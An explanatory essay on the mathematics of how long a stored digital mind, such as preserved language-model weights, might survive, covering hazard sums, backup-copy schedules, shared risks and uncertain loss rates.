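# Estimating the probability that a digital mind survives indefinitely

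## What has to survive, and what a survival probability is

A digital mind is a mind, artificial or copied from a brain, that runs as software. Its keeper (the company, archive, state or other body that stores or runs it) can copy it to a new machine whenever the old one fails, so it has no fixed lifespan, unlike a human, whose body wears out. Anyone who plans for a digital mind therefore needs an estimate of how long it will last. Making that estimate requires some probability theory, some philosophy of personal identity, a view of how institutions behave and, for the longest spans, some physics.

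Stored language models offer a concrete case, although philosophers disagree about whether today's models have minds, and nobody has yet copied a human brain into software. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the AI company Anthropic commits to keeping the weights (the learned numbers that fix how a model behaves) of every model it releases publicly, for at least as long as the company exists. Claude Opus 3 became the first model to go through the full retirement process on 5 January 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Retirement normally ends public access while the company keeps the weights internally, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*, but paying subscribers can still use Claude Opus 3.

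Suppose that one of these files holds a mind. What is the probability that it still exists in 100 years, that it still exists in a billion years, and that it exists forever? The promise lasts only as long as the company, so it doesn't determine any of these probabilities. Before calculating them, we also have to specify what "it exists" means, because it could mean several things with very different probabilities.

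### Choosing the event

*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008), a mathematical paper on what it would take for anything to last for ever, defines survival loosely enough to cover a species, a civilisation or the data on a hard drive. A subject survives as long as it remains in some given state, and loss is permanent. A paused mind has therefore not been lost if someone can restart it, however long the pause. Onlookers also cannot always tell at the time whether something has been lost. If nobody in 2300 can read an old tape, but an engineer in 2400 builds a machine that can, the contents survived throughout.

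The definition leaves the "given state" blank. For a digital mind there are at least five ways to fill it in.

The minimum requirement for a stored file is that it remain an **intact record**. Even this requires deciding how much error to tolerate, such as whether a file with one wrong digit in a trillion is still the same record. The essay *Model weight preservation*, written in response to Anthropic's promise, suggests that mild changes to a model's weights might preserve about as much of what matters as exact storage would. The record's contents also matter. In current language models, most of the psychology is in the weights, but whatever a model picks up during a conversation is held in temporary activity or outside memory, so an archive of weights omits it.

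A **record that can still be run** is a stricter event than an intact record. Running the weights also requires the model's architecture, the code that executes it, and hardware that can run that code or emulate the machine that once did. A perfect file that no machine can execute counts only as an intact record.

A **running process** is an awkward choice for what has to survive, because a process can stop and restart, while loss in Eubanks's sense happens only once. Anyone who chooses it has to decide whether every interruption is fatal, in which case a power cut kills the mind. Otherwise, the estimate has to cover whether the mind will ever run again, which depends on whether a record survives that someone can run and eventually does. The choice also affects cost. *Model weight preservation* estimates that storing one copy of a model's weights costs under $100 a year, and that preserving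 all the hardware that runs the model costs six to eight orders of magnitude more. These figures came from three language models, so they deserve little trust individually, but the gap is so wide that even large errors would not close it.

*Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) analyses the probability that **at least one copy survives**. Defining survival this way can change the answer more than any improvement in storage. If ten copies each have a 1% risk of destruction every year, their fates are independent, and nobody replaces the losses, then any particular copy has a 37% chance of lasting a century. The chance that at least one of the ten does is about 99%. Most of that gain depends on the assumption of independence, and Sandberg and Armstrong expect common-cause risks, which destroy all copies at once, to dominate in practice.

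Finally, someone might care only about a **successor with the same aims**. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) notes that courts will need to know which AI did what, yet AI agents copy themselves, split, merge and vanish, and a single conversation can move between chips on different continents. It therefore identifies an individual AI by a stable, coherent set of goals rather than by a machine, model or conversation. The article is about liability, but its test can also be used to define survival. An agent defined by its goals could outlive every file that once composed it. It could also end while every file sat undamaged in an archive, if the system acting on those goals came to pursue others. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study of whether advanced AI could make institutions last for millions of years, treats stored minds partly as a means of preserving an institution's aims.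 The institution could restart an unaltered copy whenever it needed a judgement faithful to its founding values. Such occasional restarts would offer little to someone who wants the mind itself to go on.

### Whether a copy is the same individual

Eubanks counts the survival of any copy as the survival of the subject only where people accept a copy as good enough, as they do for tax records but not for an oil painting. There is no such agreement about minds. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey that asked about 1,000 philosophers to consider a brain replaced by a digital emulation. Of these, 27.5% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, 54.2% said the person dies, and the rest gave other answers. The question concerned a move from brain to computer, which a mind that began as software does not make when its keeper copies it,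 but copying it still raises the puzzle about duplicates.

*Model weight preservation* uses an analogy to question whether saving a model's weights lets it survive. A person who learns that a laboratory will keep their DNA, and later use it to create new people, has no reason to expect to wake up as one of them. Weights, unlike DNA, encode a psychology, but the essay replies that a perfect psychological double in a distant galaxy would not keep anyone alive either. This reply is weaker than it looks because the double arose independently, while a copied file owes its contents to the original. The essay itself considers a view on which this causal link lets the original survive. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation. If that entity is what should survive, archiving the weights without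 the conversation does not preserve it. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015) defends as coherent the view that identity can be lost in copying even though the mind survives.

An estimate must state which answer to this dispute it assumes, but it does not have to resolve the dispute. For example, it could usefully give a 37% chance that a record can still be run in a century, assuming that running the record continues the same individual. Including doubt about that assumption in the 37% would make the figure less useful, because better archives make the record more likely to last but provide no evidence that running it continues the same individual.

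### Survival probability and hazard

With the event fixed, the survival probability S(t) is the probability that the thing in question still exists at time t. The hazard is the probability of loss in the next period, given survival up to its start. If h₁ is the hazard in the first year, h₂ in the second and so on, then surviving t years means getting through each in turn:

S(t) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₜ)

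Because loss is permanent, S(t) never increases. Indefinite survival means that the loss never happens, and its probability is the limit of S(t) as t grows without bound.

In the simplest case, the hazard h is constant, so S(t) = (1 − h)ᵗ. If h is 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The half-life, the time at which S(t) reaches one half, is ln 2 / −ln 0.99, or 69 years. After 1,000 years, about 4 records in 100,000 remain. The probability of surviving a billion years has more than four million zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

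| Hazard per year | Half-life | 100 years | 1,000 years | A billion years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 years | 37% | 0.004% | below 10^−4,000,000 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 years | 99% | 90% | below 10^−43,000 | 0 |
| 1 in a million | 690,000 years | 99.99% | 99.9% | about 10^−434 | 0 |
| 1 in a billion | 690 million years | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 37% | 0 |

The limit of zero in the last column holds for any constant hazard above zero, as Eubanks points out, and as Sandberg and Armstrong do too. S(t) eventually drops below any positive probability, however small. At 1% a year, it passes one in a million after about 1,375 years, and a smaller hazard only delays this. The limit can be above zero only if the hazard keeps falling towards zero, though that alone is not enough.

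### Four quantities that people confuse

The table separates the probability of surviving to a given date from the probability of never being lost. With a hazard of one in a billion, a digital mind is nearly certain to survive to any date a human institution has ever planned for, but it has no chance of surviving forever.

Expected lifespan is the average lifespan over all possible outcomes. At a constant 1% risk a year it is 100 years, well above the half-life of 69, because a few very long survivals pull up the average. This average can be very misleading. If a record faces a 99% chance of deletion in its first year and no risk after that, its expected lifespan is infinite, but it has only a 1% chance of surviving the first year. An infinite average also doesn't imply any chance of lasting for ever. Suppose a record has a one-half chance of lasting exactly one year, a quarter chance of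 two years, an eighth of four, and so on, with the probability halving and the span doubling each time. Each possibility adds half a year to the average, so the average is infinite even though every possible lifespan is finite.

Most of the mathematics leaves out how much thinking the mind does. Eubanks comes closest to including it, with a game in which a subject faces an environment that is deadly, neutral or favourable at each turn. Before seeing which, the subject chooses to engage, pass or destroy itself. Engaging lengthens its life on a favourable turn and kills it on a deadly one. Passing is always safe but adds nothing, so a subject that always passes never dies and its score stays at zero.

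A mind in cold storage may survive for a million years as a record without having a single thought. A mind that runs at a hundred times human speed for ten years and is then lost does as much thinking as one that runs at human speed for a thousand years, even though it survives for only ten. Someone planning for a mind's welfare, or for the work it might do, may care far more about its total amount of thinking than about how long it survives. Calculating that total from S(t) also requires knowing how often and how fast the mind will run.

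### Chance, credence and three layers of uncertainty

So far we have assumed that the hazards are known. In practice nobody knows them, so "probability" can mean two things. Chance is how probable an event is given the true state of the world. Credence is how confident someone should be that the event will happen, given the evidence they have.

*AGI and Lock-in* makes nearly the same distinction. It treats chance as the forecast of an extremely well-informed observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still regards things such as the weather as random. In the paper, calling an institution "50% likely to be very stable" means having 50% credence that its chance of lasting a very long time is high. More research could move that credence towards 0 or 100%, which it could not do if the institution were known to have a 50% chance of lasting.

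Uncertainty about a digital mind's future has three layers. The simplest is luck under known risks. If 100,000 records each have a known, independent 1% chance of being lost each year, about four will remain after 1,000 years, but we can't learn which four by studying the risk.

The risk levels may be unknown. Suppose someone's evidence equally supports a constant risk of 1% a year and one of 0.01% a year. The chance of lasting 1,000 years is then either 0.004% or 90%, so their credence that the mind will last that long should be about 45%.

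The whole model could also be wrong, because it omits a danger or because the physics behind it fails over timescales that nobody has tested. *AGI and Lock-in* argues for extreme stability, and gives at least 20% credence to the claim that a society stable for a trillion years is feasible, meaning that a determined civilisation could build one, not that one will. But it concedes that its arguments do not exclude every source of drift in an AI system's values, and that people have studied a universe some 13 billion years old for only a few hundred years.

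When a calculated risk is very small, the chance that the calculation is wrong can matter far more than the calculated risk itself. Suppose a careful calculation gives a one-in-a-trillion probability of losing a record over a billion years. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that the calculation rests on a mistake, and a 50% chance of loss if it does, should put the risk at about 0.5%. That is five billion times the calculated figure, and adding more disks to the calculation will not lower it.

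## When the chance of lasting forever is above zero

A digital mind has a chance of lasting forever only if its hazard falls fast enough. If the hazard in every future period is below 1 and all these hazards add up to a finite number, the probability of indefinite survival is above zero. Such hazards are called a summable risk. If the sum grows without bound, the probability is zero.

### Why the sum of the hazards decides

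The proof does not require the periods to be independent, because each hazard is already the probability of loss given survival up to that point.

Suppose first that the sum grows without bound. For any hazard h, 1 − h is at most e^(−h). Multiplying these inequalities together for the first t periods gives

S(t) ≤ e^−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₜ)

As the sum in the exponent grows, the right-hand side falls towards zero and takes S(t) with it.

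Now suppose that the sum of the hazards is finite and that every hazard is below 1. Because the sum is finite, there is some period N after which the remaining hazards add up to less than one half. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so a mind that survives through period N has less than a one-half chance of being lost afterwards and more than a one-half chance of lasting forever. The chance of surviving through period N is a product of finitely many factors, all above zero, so it is also above zero. Multiplying the two chances gives a positive probability of indefinite survival. If any hazard equals 1, that probability is zero, because loss by the end of that period is certain.

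A set of university lecture notes, *Infinite Products*, reaches the same result by taking logarithms, which turns the product into a sum of terms log(1 − h). When h is small, log(1 − h) is very close to −h, so the sum of the logarithms is finite exactly when the sum of the hazards is.

Given infinite time, an event must eventually happen if its chance per period stays above some fixed positive level. A nonzero chance in every period is not enough, though people often argue that it is. If the risk is summable, meaning that the risks of all future periods add up to a finite total, the event may never happen even though every period carries some danger.

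### Hazards that look alike for a very long time

Suppose the hazard in period n is 0.01/n². The hazards add up to 0.01 × π²/6, or about 0.016, and the chance of lasting forever is about 98%. If the hazard is 0.01/n instead, it still falls towards zero, but the sum grows without limit. Between periods 10 and 100, the mind faces about a tenth of the hazard it faced between periods 1 and 10, for about ten times as long, so each tenfold increase in age reduces the remaining chance by roughly the same 2.3%. Lasting forever takes infinitely many tenfold increases, so the chance of it is zero.

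| Hazard in period n | 100 periods | A billion periods | 10^100 periods | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01/n | 95% | 81% | 10% | 0 |
| 0.01/n^1.1 | 96% | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.01/n² | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

In the middle row, raising the exponent from 1 to 1.1 makes almost no difference over the first 100 periods, but it increases the chance of lasting forever from zero to 90%. Eubanks shows that any exponent above 1 makes this chance greater than zero. He compares summable risks by their "years at risk", the number of years at the first year's hazard that would carry as much danger as the entire infinite future. This is about 1.6 years for 0.01/n² and about 10.5 years for 0.01/n^1.1, and it grows without limit as the exponent approaches 1.

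Survival can be possible even when its probability is zero. A fair coin could land heads on every one of infinitely many tosses, although the standard probability of this is zero. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, proposes a finer scale that uses the hyperreals, a number system that includes infinite numbers and infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. One of his examples resembles a mind facing an endless series of hazards with probabilities 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance of surviving the first n hazards is 1/(n + 1), which has a limit of zero. Instead of taking the limit, Ord would evaluate the survival probability at an infinite time, which gives an infinitesimal. This lets him rank prospects that standard probability treats as equal. For example, if someone tosses the coin twice as fast, their infinitesimal chance of never seeing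 tails is the square of the original chance. The proposal is only a sketch, and it does not change S(t) at any finite date.

### Why no record can settle the question

Even if we knew an archive's exact hazard in each of the past million years, we could not tell whether its chance of lasting forever is above zero. The hazard might keep falling as 0.01/n², which would make the sum of the hazards finite, or it might level off next year and stay constant, which would make the sum infinite. Both futures fit the data because they differ only in years that nobody has observed.

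Medical statisticians face a version of this problem when they ask whether a treatment cures people or only delays relapse. They use "cure models", in which the survival curve levels off above zero because some patients will never relapse. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* that estimating the cured share requires following patients past the time by which every uncured patient would have relapsed. With shorter follow-up, a cured patient and one who has not relapsed yet look the same in the data. No finite period of observation is long enough for a digital mind, because a record with a constant hazard has no date by which it must have failed.

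A survival curve that looks flat can also mislead. In *No cure for cure models*, Putter and Andersen (2026) simulated 5,000 subjects whose hazard rose and fell in a wave, coming close to zero at regular intervals. When they stopped observing between times 2 and 3, during a lull, the curves for the two halves of the sample seemed to level off at 56% and 54%. The data passed the standard tests for a permanent plateau and for sufficient follow-up. When they extended observation to between times 6 and 7, the curves levelled off at about 25% and the data passed both tests again, even though the true survival probability tends to zero. Putter and Andersen chose the wave to illustrate the problem, but the hazard for an archive could easily follow a similar pattern, with quiet centuries between wars.

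Anyone who claims that a digital mind has some chance of lasting forever therefore needs a reason to expect the hazard to keep falling. Making more copies of the mind is the best-understood way this might happen.

### One more copy every year

Eubanks considers data on a hard drive that has a one-half chance of failing each year. The owner adds one drive a year, in an independent location, and rebuilds any drive that fails, so that year n always begins with n copies. The data disappear only if every drive fails in the same year. That has a probability of 1/2 in the first year, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on. These hazards add up to 1, which is finite, and the probability of lasting forever is

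(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8) … = 0.289

So data on a storage medium that fails half the time can have a 29% chance of lasting forever if the number of copies grows by just one a year. Most of the risk is in the early years, and data that survive the first ten have a 99.9% chance of lasting forever. Starting with ten drives instead of one, and still adding one a year, raises the initial chance from 29% to 99.8%.

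### Being many and predicting well

Eubanks describes two ways to make hazards fall. His model for the first, a "multiple independent copies" system, is life on Earth, which survives by multiplying and varying. Something that cannot copy itself has to survive as a "single intelligent system", which foresees dangers and avoids them.

He contrasts the two using his survival game, in which a subject chooses each turn whether to engage with an environment that may be deadly. Suppose engaging is safe on every odd turn except odd multiples of 999, when it is deadly. A varied population will include some members that happen to sit out turn 999. The rest die, and the survivors multiply until the next cull at turn 2,997. No member has to understand the rule. A single subject that has learned "odd turns are safe" dies on turn 999 unless it has found a broader pattern that predicts the exception. It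 can sit out any turn it can't predict, but to live without limit it must engage infinitely often, and its predictions must improve fast enough that the chances of a fatal mistake on each turn add up to a finite total. Eubanks thinks both strategies can work, and that a population is more robust.

A digital mind could use both numbers and variety to survive. Exact copies add numbers but no variety, so a flaw that destroys one copy may destroy them all. Varying the copies gives better protection, but then someone has to decide whether a surviving variant still counts as the same mind.

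Eubanks also argues that a single intelligent system can be a danger to itself. To last indefinitely, it must be able to replace its parts and revise its own rules, including any rule against self-destruction. To be sure of never dropping that rule, it would have to work out every situation it might meet, every change it might then make to itself, and every change the altered version might make. Eubanks compares this to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it eventually stops. Eubanks concludes that no general method can determine whether a self-modifying system will eventually destroy itself. He then multiplies the system's survival probability by 1 − Ω. Ω, a number defined by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, is roughly the probability that a randomly chosen program halts, and nobody can compute it exactly.

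The undecidability result is sound, but this penalty does not follow from it. Turing's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but engineers can still prove that some programs will never take a particular step. Eubanks acknowledges work on software tools that do this for many practical programs. A carefully designed mind is also not a random draw from all possible programs, so Ω is not its probability of self-destruction. If the mind has a keeper, the keeper can store an unmodified version before each change, so that a fatal change destroys only the copies that adopted it.

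### How few copies are enough

Sandberg and Armstrong show that the number of copies can grow as slowly as the logarithm of time, which is slower than adding one copy per period, and still leave a nonzero chance of lasting forever. Suppose each copy has an independent probability µ of failing in each period, and the survivors replace all failed copies before the next period begins. With N copies, the hazard is µ^N, the chance that they all fail in the same period. N has to grow because a constant N keeps the hazard constant, which makes eventual loss of all copies certain.

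Now let the number of copies at time t be log_a(t), the power to which some number a must be raised to give t. Since µ equals a^(log_a µ), the hazard becomes

µ^(log_a t) = t^(log_a µ)

This is t raised to a fixed negative power. As with the exponents in the table above, the hazards have a finite sum exactly when that power is below −1, which happens when a is between 1 and 1/µ. At a = 1/µ the hazard is 1/t, which falls just too slowly for the sum to be finite.

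Take µ = 0.1, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic rather than for its resemblance to real disks, and a = 5. The power is then about −1.43. The formula needs one adjustment, because log₅(1) is zero and a mind with no copies is already gone. So the keeper rounds up to a whole number and always has at least one copy. The schedule looks like this:

| Copies | Periods | Hazard per period | Chance of surviving this stage |
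|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 5 | 10% | 59% |
| 2 | 6 to 25 | 1% | 82% |
| 3 | 26 to 125 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 4 | 126 to 625 | 0.01% | 95% |
| 13 | about 244 million to 1.2 billion | 1 in 10 trillion | 99.99% |

After a billion periods, the keeper needs only 13 copies. Under this schedule, the mind has about a 40% chance of lasting forever. Keeping at least three copies from the start raises that chance to about 80%.

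The table also helps show why a must be below 1/µ. From two copies onwards, each stage lasts five times as long as the one before, at a tenth of the hazard, so its total risk is about half as large and the risks add up to a finite sum. If a were 10, each stage would last ten times as long at a tenth of the hazard, so every stage would add the same risk and the total would grow without limit.

Sandberg and Armstrong point out that there is no slowest schedule that works. A keeper can always delay the next copy by one more period, which slightly lowers the probability of surviving forever but keeps it above zero.

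### Two steps in the paper that need correcting

Sandberg and Armstrong's formula for how much copying this schedule requires contains a slip. They write that the copying factor R must satisfy R × µ × log_a(n) = log_a(n + 1), so that R falls towards 1/µ. But µ is the share of copies that fail, and only the surviving share, 1 − µ, can be copied. The equation should have 1 − µ in place of µ, and R then tends to 1/(1 − µ). With µ = 0.1, the survivors have to multiply by about 1.11 each period, whereas the printed formula gives 10. A keeper with 13 copies loses 1.3 of them in an average period and makes 1.3 replacements, plus a new copy on the rare occasions when the schedule calls for one. The required copying rate is still bounded, as the paper concludes, but reliable storage needs much less copying than the printed formula implies.

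The other problem concerns risks that fall over time. Suppose each copy's risk in period t is k·t^(−α), where k is below 1 and α is positive. If α is above 1, the risk to a single copy is already summable and no backup is necessary. For α below 1, the paper concludes that the number of copies must still grow logarithmically. A direct calculation gives a better result. If the keeper repairs all losses within one period, N copies face a hazard of

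(k·t^(−α))^N = k^N · t^(−αN)

These hazards have a finite sum whenever αN is above 1, so a constant number of copies is enough if it is greater than 1/α.

For example, suppose each copy's risk is 0.1/√t, so that k is 0.1 and α is one half. Two copies face a combined hazard of 0.01/t, which gives zero chance of lasting forever. Three copies face a combined hazard of 0.001/t^1.5, which gives a chance of about 99.7%, so the keeper does not ever need to add a fourth.

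The paper reaches its more demanding answer by measuring time in units that each carry the same risk to a copy, then applying the constant-risk result. As the risk falls, each unit covers more real time. After a million periods, a copy in this example faces a risk of one in 10,000 per period, so one unit lasts about 1,000 periods. Applying the constant-risk formula to that unit assumes that failed copies are not replaced until the unit ends, which in effect slows repairs too. If repairs still take one period, the number of copies does not have to grow.

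### What a fixed number of copies can achieve

Any real keeper has a limited budget, and the accelerating expansion of the universe would eventually stop the number of copies from growing. Jagers and Zuyev (2020), in *Populations in environments with a soft carrying capacity are eventually extinct*, consider a population that may exceed its habitat's capacity K but does not tend to grow when it is at or above K. They assume that at every step, whatever has happened before, the probability that the next change is a single death is at least some fixed ε > 0. They prove that such a population dies out with probability 1. Whenever it drops below K, it is at most K − 1 deaths from extinction, and the chance of that many deaths in a row is at least ε^(K−1). This chance may be tiny, but the population keeps returning below K until such a run occurs. Jagers and Zuyev add that the result can fail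 if the risk of death falls quickly enough, which is consistent with the finite-sum condition.

But extinction may take an extremely long time. In *On the Establishment, Persistence, and Inevitable Extinction of Populations*, Hamza, Jagers and Klebaner (2014) study populations that tend to grow when below capacity and shrink when above it. Those that avoid dying out early typically persist for a time that increases exponentially with the capacity, K. The same relationship explains why Sandberg and Armstrong's model needs so few copies. With µ = 0.1 and prompt repair, each additional copy makes the expected lifespan ten times longer, so the number of copies needed to reach a given age grows only with the logarithm of that age. If the number of copies stayed at thirteen, the half-life would be about seven trillion periods.

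### Risks that all copies share

All these results assume that copies fail independently. Sandberg and Armstrong show that copying still works when failures are substantially correlated. In one of their examples, a fraction of the copies always share the same fate while the rest fail independently. If that fraction is 80%, a keeper needs 60 copies to match the safety of 13 independent ones, but the number still has to grow only logarithmically with time. Growth would remain slow even if the keeper had to square the number of copies to compensate, for instance because a large collection attracted attackers. If compensating took exponentially more copies, their number would have to grow roughly in proportion to time.

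A common-cause risk is different because additional copies do nothing to reduce it. If its probability in period t is c(t), the total hazard is

c(t) + (1 − c(t)) × µ^N(t)

Copying can make the second term as small as the keeper wants, but the total is never less than c(t). If c(t) never falls below some positive level ε, then S(t) is at most (1 − ε)^t, which tends to zero. Eubanks makes this point about his growing collection of hard drives, using a giant comet as the example. However small ε is, it reduces his 29% chance of lasting forever to zero.

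A shared risk also limits how much copying helps over finite periods. Suppose that µ is 0.1 and that a common-cause disaster has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each period. With six copies, the risk of losing them all to independent failures is also one in a million, for a total of about two in a million. A seventh copy lowers the total to 1.1 in a million, and an eighth to 1.01. Even a million copies would leave the half-life at about 690,000 periods. Once an archive has eight copies, money for making it safer is better spent on reducing the shared risk than on more copies.

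Removing the floor is necessary for any chance of lasting forever, but not sufficient. The common-cause risks must also have a finite sum. If the common-cause risk falls as 0.01/n, for example, it eventually drops below every positive level, but its sum is infinite, so the chance of lasting forever is still zero.

### When the repair system fails

Some common-cause risks come from the backup system itself. It has to detect when a copy has failed, find a good one and make a replacement. Sandberg and Armstrong point out that errors in any of these tasks can threaten the whole collection. The danger is easy to underestimate because a broken repair system destroys nothing at first. If repairs stopped unnoticed for the 13 copies with a half-life of seven trillion periods, the copies would disappear one by one, and there would be about an even chance of losing all of them within 28 periods. Almost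 all of their safety came from prompt replacement, so the archive can last only about as long as its repair system keeps working.

Their remedy is to back up the repair systems too. Several independent systems each maintain the copies, a higher-level system replaces any that fail, and the number of repair systems grows with the logarithm of time, as the number of copies does. The higher-level system can also fail, so it eventually needs its own backups. The result is a tree that grows taller very slowly, with copies as its leaves and repair systems as its branches.

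The tree works only if its branches fail independently, which is hard to arrange when they all follow one design. If every repair system runs the same software, one bug could stop them all at once or make them overwrite good copies with damaged ones. Sandberg and Armstrong accept that enlarging the tree brings no further benefit once such shared risks dominate.

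## Estimating survival when the rate of loss is unknown

The copying schedules above assume a known failure risk, such as 10% per period. No keeper knows the risk to an archive that precisely, and a keeper's best guess could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. An estimate therefore has to combine the survival probabilities calculated for several possible rates.

### Average the survival curves, not the rates

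Suppose someone thinks a digital mind's annual risk of loss is constant and equally likely to be 1% or 0.001%. How likely is the mind to last 1,000 years?

If the annual risk of loss is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, as in the earlier example, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is the average of the chances at each rate. Those chances are about 0.004% and 90%, so the average is about 45%. Averaging the rates instead gives a risk of 0.505% a year and a survival chance of about 0.6%. This is a mistake because the person making the estimate is certain that the risk is not 0.505%.

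The shortcut of using the average rate never overestimates the probability of survival, but it can underestimate it. Once a rate is high enough to make loss almost certain, raising it further barely changes the probability of survival, while lowering it can increase that probability substantially. The probability of surviving to any given date is a convex function of the rate, so its average over the possible rates is at least as high as its value at the average rate. Not knowing the rate doesn't make a mind safer, because it changes only our credence that the mind will survive, not the chance that it will.

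### Sozou's curve

With more than two candidate rates, the keeper needs a prior, a distribution of credence over all the rates that might be true. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, worked out the consequences of one simple prior. He wanted to explain why people and animals discount delayed rewards less and less steeply as the delay grows. For example, many people would take $1 million today over $1.1 million tomorrow, yet prefer $1.1 million in 366 days to $1 million in 365. If a reward is worth having only when the recipient survives to collect it, its value should shrink in line with the probability of survival, so the same formula describes both the discounting and the survival probability.

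Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, set out the derivation in continuous time. At a constant rate λ, the survival probability is e^(−λt), which for small rates is almost the same as the yearly formula. Sozou's prior over λ is exponential with mean k, so its density is (1/k)e^(−λ/k). It gives the most weight to rates near zero and less and less to higher ones. Weighting each survival curve by this density and adding them up gives

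S(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) × 1/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

where the integral runs over all rates from zero upwards. With k at 1% a year, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is 1/11, or 9%. A rate known to be exactly 1% gives e^(−10), or 0.005%. The two estimates have the same average rate and differ by a factor of 2,000.

The 9% comes almost entirely from the low end of the prior. A mind is likely to last 1,000 years only if its rate of loss is below roughly one in 1,000 per year, and under Sozou's prior the credence in such rates is 9.5%. Similarly, the probability of lasting a million years is 0.01%, as is the credence in rates below one in a million. As a rule of thumb for smooth priors like this one, the probability of surviving to a distant date t is close to the credence that the rate is below 1/t.

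### An infinite expected lifespan with no chance of lasting forever

Under Sozou's curve with k at 1%, the mind has an even chance of being lost within 100 years, yet its expected lifespan is infinite. Expected lifespan is the area under the survival curve, and the area up to date T is (1/k) × ln(1 + kT). The first billion years contribute only about 1,600 years to the average, but each tenfold increase in T after that adds about 230 more, so the total grows without limit. Averaging over the possible loss rates gives the same result, because a mind with rate λ lasts 1/λ years on average and the prior puts enough credence near zero to make the average of 1/λ infinite.

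Yet the probability of indefinite survival is zero, because 1/(1 + kt) tends to zero.

Whether the average is infinite depends on the shape of the prior near zero. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, use the gamma distribution, a family of priors with a shape parameter α and a second parameter β. The survival curve becomes

S(t) = (1 + t/β)^(−α)

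and the mean rate is α/β. Sozou's prior is the case α = 1. A smaller α puts more credence near zero. Schultheis and colleagues prove a theorem about total expected reward that, for a constant reward per year, amounts to a condition on expected lifespan: it is finite if α is above 1 and infinite otherwise. With the mean rate still at 1%, α = 2 gives an expected lifespan of 200 years. Few people could say whether their own uncertainty looks more like α = 1 or α = 2, so they should not rest much on whether their expected lifespan is finite.

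The zero probability of lasting forever is far more stable. Any constant rate above zero makes eventual loss certain, so the chance of lasting forever under an unknown constant rate equals the credence that the rate is exactly zero. Any prior that spreads credence smoothly over a range of rates assigns none to that single value, however low the range extends. Someone who puts 5% credence on exactly zero gets a 5% chance of indefinite survival, but only by assuming it. This means claiming a 5% chance that no disk failure, war or software bug could ever destroy the mind, which is hard to defend for any physical object.

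Otherwise, the probability is positive only if one gives some credence to models whose hazards add up to a finite total. Suppose someone puts 90% credence on Sozou's prior and 10% on a hazard of 0.01/n² in year n, which gives a 98% chance of lasting forever. Their probability of indefinite survival is 9.8%, all of it from the second model.

If the rate of loss is constant but unknown, the estimated hazard can fall as a mind survives. Under Sozou's prior, the probability of loss in the next year, given survival so far, starts at 1% and falls to 0.1% after 900 years, because a mind that has lasted that long probably had a low rate all along. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that the estimated hazard can fall even when the true hazard is rising, if its size is uncertain. But Sozou's hazard falls only as 1/t, which is too slow for its sum over all time to be finite, so the probability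 of surviving indefinitely is still zero.

### Why the lowest rate governs the far future

Economists met the same mathematics when valuing costs and benefits centuries away. They normally reduce the value of a future dollar by a constant percentage, the discount rate r, for each year of delay. A dollar at date t is then worth e^(−rt) today, which is called the discount factor. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argued that when the rate is uncertain, one should average the discount factors. He proved that the rate implied by this average falls over time towards the lowest rate with nonzero probability.

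The same proof applies to survival. At each date, the hazard implied by the averaged curve is a weighted average of the possible rates. Each rate's weight is its prior probability multiplied by the probability of surviving to that date at that rate, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. The ratio of a higher rate's weight to the lowest rate's weight shrinks as e^(−(difference in rates) × t). In the example with even odds on 1% and 0.001%, the implied hazard starts at about 0.5% a year and falls to 0.27% after a century. After 1,000 years, the weight on the 1% rate is about one in 22,000, and the implied hazard is almost exactly 0.001%.

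The low rate dominates less completely when someone is sure that survival follows Sozou's form, 1/(1 + kt), but unsure of k. *Hyperbolic discounting of the far-distant future* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2017) shows that in the far future, the average of the possible curves then behaves like a single curve whose k is the harmonic mean of the possible values. With even odds on 1% and 0.001%, that mean is about 0.002%, twice the lower value. The curve with the lower k never completely determines the average, because the ratio between the two curves approaches a constant at late dates.

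Weitzman's result also needs rates that persist. He points out that if low rates last a very long time but not forever, the result holds for centuries and fails for later millennia. This matters a great deal for an archive, whose risk changes when its owner, country or technology changes. Suppose the risk is still either 1% or 0.001%, but chance picks one of the two afresh at regular intervals:

| How often the risk changes | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
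|---|---|
| Every year | 0.6% |
| Every century | 2% |
| Never | 50% |

If the rate is drawn afresh every year, averaging the rates is correct. The 50% figure depends on one unknown rate applying for the whole millennium.

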